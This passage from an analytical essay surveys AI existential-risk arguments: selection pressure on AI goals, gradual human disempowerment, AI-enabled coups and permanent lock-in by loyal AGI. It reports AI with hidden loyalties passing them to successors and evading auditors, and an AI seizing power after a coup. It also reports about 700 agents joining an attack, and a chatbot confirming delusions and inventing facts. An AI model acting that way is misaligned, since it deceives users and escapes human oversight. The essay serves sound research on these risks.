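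Hendrycks's historical evidence is the move from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, with rules that people could read, to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that AIs will become selfish, because people still decide which systems to copy. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders select for docility. Competition between firms need not favour selfish machines if customers want obedient ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing on their own, outside human supervision, would be very dangerous.

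Hendrycks's best answer to the domestication argument is that breeders can select only for what they can see. If a system behaves well only when someone is checking, customers who want obedience will end up selecting for apparent obedience. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the case for selection and adds that AIs could expand their influence in ways people can't reverse, but it draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper and so offers little independent support.

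### The reply from patience

Shulman and Christiano answered the older argument about distant descendants, and their answer is also relevant to Hendrycks's argument. They accept that agents which expand faster will take over, but deny that an agent has to value expansion for its own sake to expand as fast as possible.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts want only to spread. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. If the Eudaimonians stop to build a paradise in each system, the Locusts will outpace them. But they can expand exactly as the Locusts do until they have reached the furthest accessible galaxies, and only then start building their paradises.

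Carrying this plan would barely slow a probe. A probe already needs an AI, star charts and a large library of technology, which might fill many exabytes. An instruction to create good lives later might add one part in a billion to that data, and the data is only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman guessed that the extra load might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and variation in the distances between stars would matter far more. The race is also finite, because the expansion of space puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, whereas in an infinite universe even this small handicap would eventually matter.

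*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013) argues that survival and resources serve almost any long-run goal, as Bostrom had argued of machines, so someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will compete with a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. In Christiano's view, evolution made animals care about food, sex and their own young because animals can't work backwards from a distant goal. Humans are also bad at passing on their values, since children are very imprecise copies of their parents and a charity has to hire from the same pool of people as everyone else. Machines could remove both limits by planning over long periods and choosing what their successors value.

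Selection would then favour patience, because the agents with the most influence in a thousand years would be those who cared today about what happens then. Narrowly selfish concerns would fade as the people who had them died. Christiano expected the remaining long-run preferences to be fairly altruistic. He guessed that a compromise among humanity's long-run values would be worse than his own ideal by a factor of perhaps 10, and probably not 1,000.

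The paper *Should we expect the future to be good* breaks his argument into three premises and doubts this last part. An agent can be very patient without being kind, like a fanatic who wants one creed to rule forever or someone who wants endless copies of himself. The paper concludes that nobody can assign a precise probability to a good future, because too many unknown factors interact. The reply to Bostrom still holds despite this objection, since selection need not remove good values. But it need not remove bad ones either, so the outcome would depend on which values patient agents had at the start.

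### Fidelity, variation and the cost of caring

In effect, the reply is that both terms of the Price equation can be close to zero when the trait is an agent's ultimate goal. The covariance is zero if agents with different goals reproduce equally well, and the copying term is zero if successors inherit the goal exactly.

Digital copying makes exact inheritance plausible. Shulman noted that computers can compare spare copies and correct errors, which makes significant mutations far rarer than in living things. Perfect copying stops new kinds of agent from appearing by accident, but it doesn't slow the spread of a fast-growing kind that already exists. The lineage in the numerical example needs no mutations. Copying a file is also easier than passing on a goal. Developers today train each new model and can't specify its goals exactly. An AI that builds a different and cleverer successor faces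 the same difficulty, which is why Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has to work at making Agent-5 loyal.

The argument on Bostrom's side requires agents to differ in how willing they are to sacrifice other things for growth, and it is strongest if most agents are short-sighted. The online discussion *Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* treats values and foresight as substitutes. One agent may compete well because it wants power for its own sake, and another because it plans far enough ahead to see that power will serve its other aims. A contributor expects, without much confidence, that selection will act mainly on values at first and on foresight later, because the earliest systems will probably be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people. If so, good values could disappear before any agents are patient enough to protect them.

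The largest disagreement is about how much caring about something other than growth slows a population's growth. In the numerical example, the slower population's growth rate is a third lower, and it loses its majority after 708 periods. If the slowdown were one part in a trillion, as in Shulman's guess about speed, the same takeover would take about seven trillion periods. If each period were a day, that would be 19 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

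The disadvantage is that small only if the valued thing can wait. An instruction to create happy people later takes up very little room, but being happy now may use time and energy that a competitor spends on growth. While the race lasts, patient altruists have to behave like Locusts. They would drop art and play if these slowed them down, and in Bostrom's first scenario they would outsource their consciousness and leave orders to restore it afterwards. The reply therefore gives little reason to expect good lives until the competition ends.

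The reply also requires the competition to end. If settled systems are easy to attack, their owners may have to devote all their resources to defence forever. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make defence easier, and that a threatened civilisation could at least use its resources quickly on the lives it wanted to create. On Earth, rivals are close together and no cosmic horizon ends the contest, so the reply is weaker there unless agents can make agreements and keep them. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) likewise held that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Secure ownership of star systems would be one way to coordinate.

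### When it becomes too late

People can endure an ordinary decline because they notice the loss and try to reverse it, but in Bostrom's scenarios the agents that would want to reverse it become rare. Reversal gets harder over time, as the tax of just under 1% shows. At first the tax falls on 0.1% of the population, and nearly everybody else has a reason to support it. After 1,000 periods it falls on 95%, who by then hold most of the power and do not want to pay. The valued traits could still exist then, and even be more common in absolute terms, but nobody could restore their former place.

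The trend is also hard to notice while it is still easy to address. Halfway to the crossover, the faster lineage makes up only 3% of the population. If each period lasts a day, a government that needed a year to notice the trend and another year to agree on a response would act just after the faster lineage had become the majority.

Space settlement brings the deadline for agreeing on rules even further forward. A ship that leaves later at the same speed never catches the first one, so a law passed after the launch can't bind the leading colonists unless they agreed to obey it before they left. The loss might take billions of years to unfold, but it would be decided when the first fast probes left a civilisation that had not agreed on any rules. Waiting would sacrifice comparatively little, even for people who care only about settling as much of the universe as possible. Hendrycks estimated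 that slower AI development would lose at most a few galaxies a year.

The same deadline applies if Shulman and Christiano are right that colonising probes will keep whatever long-run goals they have at launch. Someone would then have to give the probes good goals before they leave.

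## Gradual disempowerment without a takeover

Bostrom's evolutionary scenario runs over thousands of generations of minds, but people could lose their influence much sooner, within existing institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. In their scenario, AI takes over more and more of the work that keeps economies, cultures and states running, until people can no longer steer any of them. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people or AI improving suddenly. A first version of the paper came out in late January 2025, a little over two months before *AI 2027*.

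### Why institutions serve people at all

People control large institutions partly through votes and through what they choose to buy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish these explicit controls from the implicit control people have because institutions can't function without them. A mine owner needs miners who are fit to dig. A king who wants an army needs healthy young men, and peasants who grow enough to feed them. Both have some reason to protect these people's welfare, even if they don't care about it. If machines can dig, fight and farm, that reason disappears, and people have to rely on the explicit controls alone.

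Being needed has never been enough to protect people. Plantation owners relied completely on enslaved people and treated them appallingly. Being needed protects people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate, by quitting, striking, emigrating or declining to fight. I therefore think the argument for gradual disempowerment is most convincing as a claim that AI would remove people's bargaining power, because the threat of refusal backs up their other rights.

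### Two earlier accounts

Christiano described a slow failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning works much better for goals that people can measure than for goals they can't. A police force can more easily train AI to reduce reported crime than to make people safe, and a company can more easily use it to raise reported satisfaction than to improve its customers' lives. At first people notice the difference and correct the measures. But as the systems get better at producing good numbers, people find it harder to work out what to correct, and eventually they understand too little of what is going on to try.

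In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story about competition between firms. Companies buy AI management software, and the ones that leave most decisions to it outperform the rest. Fully automated firms then trade mainly with one another. Nobody is in charge of the whole network, and it slowly uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Replacing one bad firm hardly helps, because another soon takes its place. In a November 2026 essay, the policy writer Dean Ball also imagined firms under pressure to remove their human managers.

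Kulveit and colleagues apply this sort of reasoning to culture and the state as well as to firms.

### Wages, customers and managers

Firms pay people to work, and people spend their wages, so firms that want customers have to make what people want. If AI does the work, people lose influence both as workers and as customers. Korinek and Suh model the conditions under which wages might fall. As people's share of spending shrinks, more of the economy serves whoever still has money, such as firms that buy chips, energy and AI services from other firms.

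People could also lose their say in economic decisions before they lose their income. Suppose a bank's AI can judge a loan application in a second, and does it better than the bank's staff. At first the bank lets staff overrule it, but managers notice that this usually loses money, so they stop asking the staff. The directors still have the legal authority to decide, but they choose among options that AI has prepared and rely on AI to explain the consequences. A bank that went back to human judgement would lose business to its rivals.

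In the milder outcome, people may grow richer while their share of spending and decisions keeps falling. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an "absolute" disempowerment, in which people have so little say in their own lives that the paper compares them to cattle on an industrial farm.

Workers can fall behind for a long time even while employers still need them. In *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point to Engels' Pause, the period from 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Power looms had displaced hand-weavers, who lacked the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in the mechanised factories, but if AI could do the new jobs too, there might be no similar recovery.

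AI has had only a small effect on employment so far. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This could be an early stage of the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear, or an ordinary technological shift that affects junior staff first.

### Culture without human carriers

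Beliefs, stories and customs compete for people's attention. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) explains that this competition has had a weak safeguard until now, because customs that ruined the communities practising them tended to die out with those communities. Ideas depend less on human carriers when AI systems can create and pass them on. AI can write the stories, choose which ones people see, and act as the friend or tutor people discuss them with. It can also produce and test new variants faster than a society can learn to resist the harmful ones.

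Sahoo gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Nobody had programmed it. Users tried to bring it out and journalists wrote about it, which put it into text that later models could learn from. Researchers then found they could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. But people provoked the persona and wrote about it, so Sydney is better evidence that a persona can spread through training data than that a culture can run without people.

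People usually notice when they can't find work, but Sahoo argues that they may not notice a cultural loss, because they judge their culture by values they learned from it. Someone who grew up with AI companions might prefer them to human friends and feel that nothing was missing. Sahoo gives no data for this argument, and it makes the theory hard to test, because if contentment can be a symptom of the loss, contented people can't count as evidence against it. A fair test would need signs that others can check, such as whether people come to believe false things.

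### The state and its tax base

A government depends on people for money, staff, soldiers and cooperation. Officials can leak documents or resign, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general strike can stop a country. AI that did the work of officials and soldiers would weaken all these checks, even if the constitution stayed the same.

The change is easiest to see in taxes. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and the rest goes to owners. The state taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 20%. AI then reduces wages to 6% of national income, while tax rates stay the same.

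| Share of national income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60% | 6% |
| Tax on wages | 18% | 1.8% |
| Owners' income | 40% | 94% |
| Tax on owners' income | 8% | 18.8% |
| Total tax | 26% | 20.6% |

A higher tax on wages can't make up the loss, since even a rate of 100% would raise at most 6% of national income. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of the economy:

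(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 1, the maximum in this example falls from 37.5% to 5.7%.

The state could still restore its total revenue to 26% of national income by raising the tax on owners' income from 20% to just under 26%. If AI also made the economy ten times as large, even the tax on wages would bring in as much money as before. The bigger change is that the government would have less need to keep workers happy. Workers used to supply 69% of its tax revenue, but after the increase in owners' tax they would supply about 7%, so a strike or a wave of emigration would barely affect the budget.

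Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce new taxes before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies already use for billing. Governments would collect it where customers use a model, so countries without AI companies would also receive money. Because the tax would apply only to final consumption, governments would still depend on people's spending. But that dependence would give people little leverage if most of their income came from the government.

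### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their income from sources that depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and a common theory is that rulers who don't need taxpayers have less reason to listen to them. Irwin and colleagues cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Citizens there have little say in who governs them, but many live comfortably. The Gulf monarchies support the idea that people without economic leverage may have little political voice, but they are poor evidence that the state will stop looking after such people.

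Other resource-rich countries don't fit even the political part of the theory. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. It saves oil revenue in a public fund and continues to tax wages. Botswana has depended heavily on diamonds, yet it has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed all that time. Venezuela itself was a democracy for about forty years while it lived on oil. For much of its history as an oil state, Kuwait had an elected parliament that could question ministers, although the emir suspended it in 2024.

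Norway and Botswana suggest that good institutions can survive a resource windfall if they exist before the money comes in. Today's rich democracies would be in that position when AI arrives, since they already have working courts, tax offices and elections. But oil revenue replaces only the taxes people pay. Norway still needs people to teach, nurse, keep order and run the oil platforms, and sufficiently capable AI could replace those workers too.

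The Gulf states are a closer match in this respect, because foreign workers do much of the work there. They also show the limits of the theory about dependence. A government's need for workers doesn't guarantee them political influence, since the Gulf states give migrants almost no political rights.

### How one loss leads to another

People could use the influence they keep in one area to defend themselves in another. Voters could support taxes on automated firms, for example, and customers could boycott them. Kulveit and colleagues think these defences would weaken together, because economic power affects politics and culture, and changes in culture affect how people vote and spend.

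Suppose a parliament is considering a law to reserve certain jobs for people. Automated firms oppose it and can afford a large campaign. The finance ministry depends on their taxes and warns of a shortfall. Many voters learn about the law from AI assistants, some of which the same firms own. Ministers worry that a neighbouring country without such a law will grow faster. None of these obstacles requires a conspiracy, and each would have been smaller when people still earned most of the country's income.

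Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". People would need economic or political influence to reverse it, and they would have lost both. They might also depend on AI for food, electricity and medicine, so switching it off would harm them first.

Lost skills could make recovery even harder. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that react to whatever crisis is most visible. They move analysts from long-term work to emergencies, and the experts who could have foreseen slower dangers leave. Once too little expertise remains, rebuilding it costs more than a government will pay while AI does the job cheaply. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These numbers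 come from one author's model, so they can't be used to predict how long the process would take in reality. Sahoo proposes making governments deliberately inefficient by protecting budgets for long-term institutions and reserving some important decisions for people.

The case that disempowerment is irreversible is much stronger for its last stages than for its early ones. Countries have recovered democracy after decades of dictatorship, but the dictators still needed human soldiers, officials and workers. If no such need remained, the outcome would be closest to one of Bostrom's whimpers, with much of what people value slowly disappearing.

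### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of disempowerment in actual AI use, dealt with individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had a commercial reason to hope the study would find little disempowerment. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the gradual disempowerment paper and might have welcomed finding a lot.

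Sharma and colleagues call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to lead to one of these problems. The potential for distorted beliefs was rated severe in cases such as Claude confirming a delusion or making up information. The potential for actions that conflict with a user's values was rated severe when the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

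Claude models also sorted the conversations. One filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
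| Severe potential for distorted value judgements, and for distorted actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user's value judgements had become distorted | None found |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | About 1 in 300 |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Some users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of theories Claude had endorsed.

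Rare problems can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The study probably undercounts the users who were harmed, since people don't always return to a conversation to report it. But the rates come from one company's product in one week, and other chatbots have different users with different habits.

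Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. However, people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. The researchers could not identify the cause.

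Users gave approving ratings to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users showed no regret. This is some evidence for Sahoo's suspicion that people can suffer a loss without noticing it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. It neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers by much, so training on users' approval may do little to fix the problem.

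This bears only indirectly on the fate of a civilisation. People can lose their jobs to AI and live under a government that no longer needs taxpayers without ever using a chatbot. They might also consult Claude about every message in a country where people hold all the power. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much disempowerment of the kind they measured.

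The findings do suggest a connection. Before AI works alone, people who use it will probably outcompete people who don't. If AI distorts what its users believe or produce, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing it. The study can't show whether this is happening, because it looked at single conversations, not at firms, elections or the same user over time. A better test of the larger claim would be to track labour's share of tax revenue in many countries and check whether governments become less responsive to citizens as it falls.

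### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment show societies sliding towards disaster with almost no resistance. He argues that the feedback in these accounts only makes things worse, whereas people in real societies interpret what is happening to them and organise against it.

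A belief can have large effects before anyone knows whether it is true. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could change laws and investment before such AI exists. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity" and points out that a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could prevent that disempowerment.

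His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it. People might also split over AI in private life, with some growing attached to it and others resenting an assistant that tells them what to do.

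He also expects the results to differ by region. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese state can control deployment more tightly. He therefore doubts that one uniform process would permanently disempower everyone.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that crushing a revolt may entrench the order people rebelled against. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before any unrest began, and he doesn't offer a method for predicting which social forces would win. Kulveit and colleagues had considered revolt, but they assumed that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

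His criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it is less help in predicting how the conflict would end. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites were easier to replace, and the government sent troops against them. Both cases fit the view that protest works best when the other side needs the protesters. If so, a social singularity would have to come early, while people still do most of the work. Regional differences would help only if places that keep people in charge could compete successfully with places that don't.

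### Owners and voters with AI of their own

Even if nobody needs their work, people could still own companies and vote. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, shareholders could use them to check everything a company's managers do, and voters could use them to check every bill for clauses against their interests. People might then control institutions better than they do now. In the tax example, they would need to pass only one modest increase to keep the state funded.

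This is a serious objection, because much of the gradual scenario depends on people failing to understand or influence events. But it doesn't solve the problem of choices that benefit each owner individually but harm them all when everyone makes them. In a made-up example, ten owners have one firm each. An owner who replaces the staff gains 5, but this weakens everyone's hold over the economy and the state, which costs each of the ten owners 1. Whatever the others do, each owner is 4 better off by replacing the staff. If all ten do so, each gains 5 but loses 10, for a net loss of 5.

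An AI that faithfully served one owner would recommend replacing the staff, while an AI that could help all ten owners reach and enforce an agreement would recommend keeping them. Aligned AI therefore protects people from this trap only if it makes binding agreements easier, not just if it helps each person pursue their own interests.

The protection would also be very uneven. Owners of large companies would have far more to bargain with than people who own nothing, whose influence would depend on their votes. Votes matter only as long as courts and officials enforce the results. Companies also may not build AI that defends its users' long-term interests. The ratings Sharma and colleagues collected suggest that what people approve of in the moment can work against them later.

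### Well served and powerless

Perhaps losing control would not matter if people lived well. Hospital patients and airline passengers leave vital decisions to others, usually with good reason. A citizen of a rich Gulf state might reasonably prefer living there to living in a poor democracy. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, and they acknowledge that users' ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

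But patients can change doctors, and the hospital still has to answer to courts and regulators. A permanently disempowered humanity would have no such remedy. Its welfare would depend on the institutions or machines in charge continuing to provide for it when they gained nothing by doing so. If there were a 1% chance each year that they stopped, the arrangement would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. The 1% is arbitrary, but any steady yearly risk compounds in the same way, and people who had lost all influence could not lower it.

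The objection does show that disempowerment and existential catastrophe are separate claims. Kulveit and colleagues treat humanity's permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be one only if it also destroyed most of humanity's potential. A civilisation that cared for powerless humans and kept learning what was worth doing might not count as a catastrophe under that definition, though anyone who thinks self-government is a large part of a good life would disagree. People who would be content with such a future still have a reason to settle its terms early, while whoever will hold power still needs something from them.

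## A small group seizes power and AI makes it permanent

Nobody plans the outcome of gradual disempowerment, but someone who wanted to rule could exploit the same change, because people can't bring down a government by refusing to work if it no longer needs their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Bostrom classed a decade-long tyranny as endurable for humankind, but one kept in power by AI could be terminal because it might last as long as civilisation does.

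### Why rulers have needed so many helpers

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. A third official fired the prosecutor, but the refusals helped turn the public against Nixon. Dictators also depend on cooperation, especially from the army.

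Someone who plans a coup therefore has to recruit people, any of whom might inform on the others. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. Their leaders often made victory look inevitable so that nobody would want to join the losing side. But even a few battalions contain many people who can change their minds.

Davidson and colleagues consider what would happen if AI could do these people's jobs. They assume systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No system available when they wrote was close to this capable. They estimated that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used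 computing power as efficiently as the brain, that company could run the equivalent of one million to ten billion people, and one person could in principle command them all.

### Obedient, disguised and hoarded AI

The most direct danger is that a head of state replaces people with AI that obeys him. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a country facing a hostile rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. The head of state could get such robots without revealing any plan for a coup, because he is the army's lawful commander and it sounds reasonable for him to ask that its weapons obey him.

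Loyal AI would also be useful in the civil service. Governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. With cheap AI workers, a president could enforce every regulation against his opponents while ignoring his friends' offences, with no official there to object or tell a journalist.

Loyalty could also be hidden. A senior executive at an AI company might train a system that appears to serve its users but actually works for him. That system could pass the same loyalty on to the models it helps build, much as Agent-4 in *AI 2027* tries to make its successor loyal to itself. Years later an army might buy a descendant of the system without knowing whom it served. In 2025 this would have been very hard to do unnoticed, because it would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might talk. If AI did the research, the executive would not need those people.

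Auditors might still find such a loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. If the company refused to share its training data, an outside auditor would be in much the same position as the team that failed.

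Finally, a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. If one project pulls far ahead by automating its research, its leaders could restrict access to the best model, citing security. They could then use it to design weapons without employees who might expose them, hack the army's existing robots, or find legal ways to weaken courts and elections. Exclusive access would also help with the other two methods, since a much better model could help its owner hide an AI's loyalties from auditors who had only weaker models.

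The coup leaders would be taking a serious risk themselves. A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power and then hand it to them, with few people left to control the AI. A human coup could therefore make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that a coup carried out with deceptive AI might succeed only until the AI turned on the coup's leaders.

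### Safeguards, and who could remove them

The proposed safeguards combine rules about what AI may do, technical ways to enforce those rules, and arrangements that give more people the power to object.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | AI that refuses to break the law; a command structure in which no individual controls enough military AI for a coup |
| AI with hidden loyalties | Independent audits with access to training data and code; AI that refuses to help insert loyalties; military AI from several suppliers |
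| Exclusive access to the best AI | Wide sharing of its abilities, including with auditors and legislators; government oversight of AI weapons research |

Each of these safeguards has gaps. An instruction to obey the law is ambiguous in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities both claim to be acting legally. Buying from several suppliers offers little protection if they all used one company's AI to develop their products. Sharing powerful AI widely could help more people obtain weapons, so if public release were too dangerous, Davidson and colleagues would share it only with auditors, staff and branches of government.

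A leader intent on taking power might also remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that some safeguards are hard for one person to remove. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself, for example, and a legislature that has gained access to information will resist losing it. They also expect that many potential usurpers would take an easy chance at power but wouldn't work for years to create one.

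The paper's last argument is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards now. The argument is less convincing to the few who can already guess that they might be in that position. The paper gives no probability for a coup and makes no claim about how many people would attempt one, but it concludes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them started at once.

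### An institution built to last

Once in power, the leaders could use AI to stay there. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They start from a group that already has uncontested military and economic power. It would then proceed roughly as follows:

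1. The rulers write a constitution that sets out what they want to preserve.
2. They train an AGI to understand the constitution and enforce it, and they staff the army and police with AI that is loyal to it.
3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. When a new question comes up, or when a working system might have changed, they start an unaltered copy of the original and ask it to judge.

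Written constitutions become harder to apply as the world changes, because their authors are dead. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. An AGI could discuss thousands of unusual cases with the founders, then be stored and later apply their views to new cases. If brain emulation became possible, the founders could also store emulations of themselves.

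Past regimes fell for reasons that might no longer apply. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten, and Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods after he died. AI enforcers would not die, so they could keep enforcing a ruler's policies after the ruler's death. Rebellions succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside, which loyal machines would not do.

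The regime could also assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to 7% of that output, and Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the regime could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

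Nobody yet knows how to give an AGI exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would have an easier version of this problem than today's companies. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, ban competing systems, and spend years checking its own systems. However, a group that seized power in the middle of an AI race would at first have to rely on hastily developed systems.

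Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so without any progress. A cautious institution could ban philosophy if new ideas threatened to change the enforcers' goals, and ban new inventions if they raised questions the constitution didn't answer. Humanity would then survive without ever developing further, which in Bostrom's terms is a crunch. A regime that wanted to expand into space would find it harder to keep its values fixed, because it would have to keep learning, and learning might change the goals of its AI.

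### Five copies and a shared mistake

The spare copies that protect stored data from random damage could also protect judgements. Suppose five copies of the original AGI vote on whether an order is consistent with the constitution, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

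or about once in 100,000 votes. That may not be good enough for a regime that expects to hold a million votes, since about ten of them would go wrong. With nine copies, a wrong majority would occur only about once in 80 million votes, and the chance of even one in a million votes would be about 1%. If the errors are independent, a few more copies make a huge difference.

But copies of one AGI have the same design, training and blind spots, so an argument that misleads one could mislead them all. If this happens on one question in a thousand, the majority will be wrong in at least one vote in a thousand, however many copies vote. Finnveden and colleagues accept that it is fair to assume errors are independent when they come from small hardware faults, but not when they come from larger disturbances. They claim only that voting removes drift that is effectively random.

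The attack on Hugging Face shows that real AI agents can be far from independent. The roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined in. If each had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have.

A careful regime could keep the copies apart and give them the evidence in different orders. It could also have copies that know little about a subject supervise those that have studied it and report any strange behavior. These precautions would catch many errors that copies pick up from experience, but they would not reliably catch a flaw in the original, because checking later systems against the original only preserves the flaw. A flaw shared by all the copies could therefore bring down the regime or commit it forever to something its founders never intended.

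### Other ways to fix the future

In a Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill describes further developments that could make a regime or a set of values last, including immortality. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might never have ended. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Immortality would matter much more for a dictator whom nobody could overthrow.

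Rulers might also be able to choose what new AI systems and even new children want. They could then create a population that sincerely supported them, and they would have no need to spy on it. MacAskill thinks this could entrench values in free societies too. He compares moral progress to scientific progress, in which, according to an idea often credited to Max Planck, new theories win because the defenders of old ones die. Parents and companies that design their successors to share their morals might end that kind of progress without meaning any harm.

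People might even make their own beliefs or loyalties permanent. A believer could make his faith immune to future evidence, or a party member could lock in her loyalty to prove it. Others might do the same under social pressure. The change would be hard to undo if it included a wish to keep it, and it would matter most among people who expected to hold power for a very long time.

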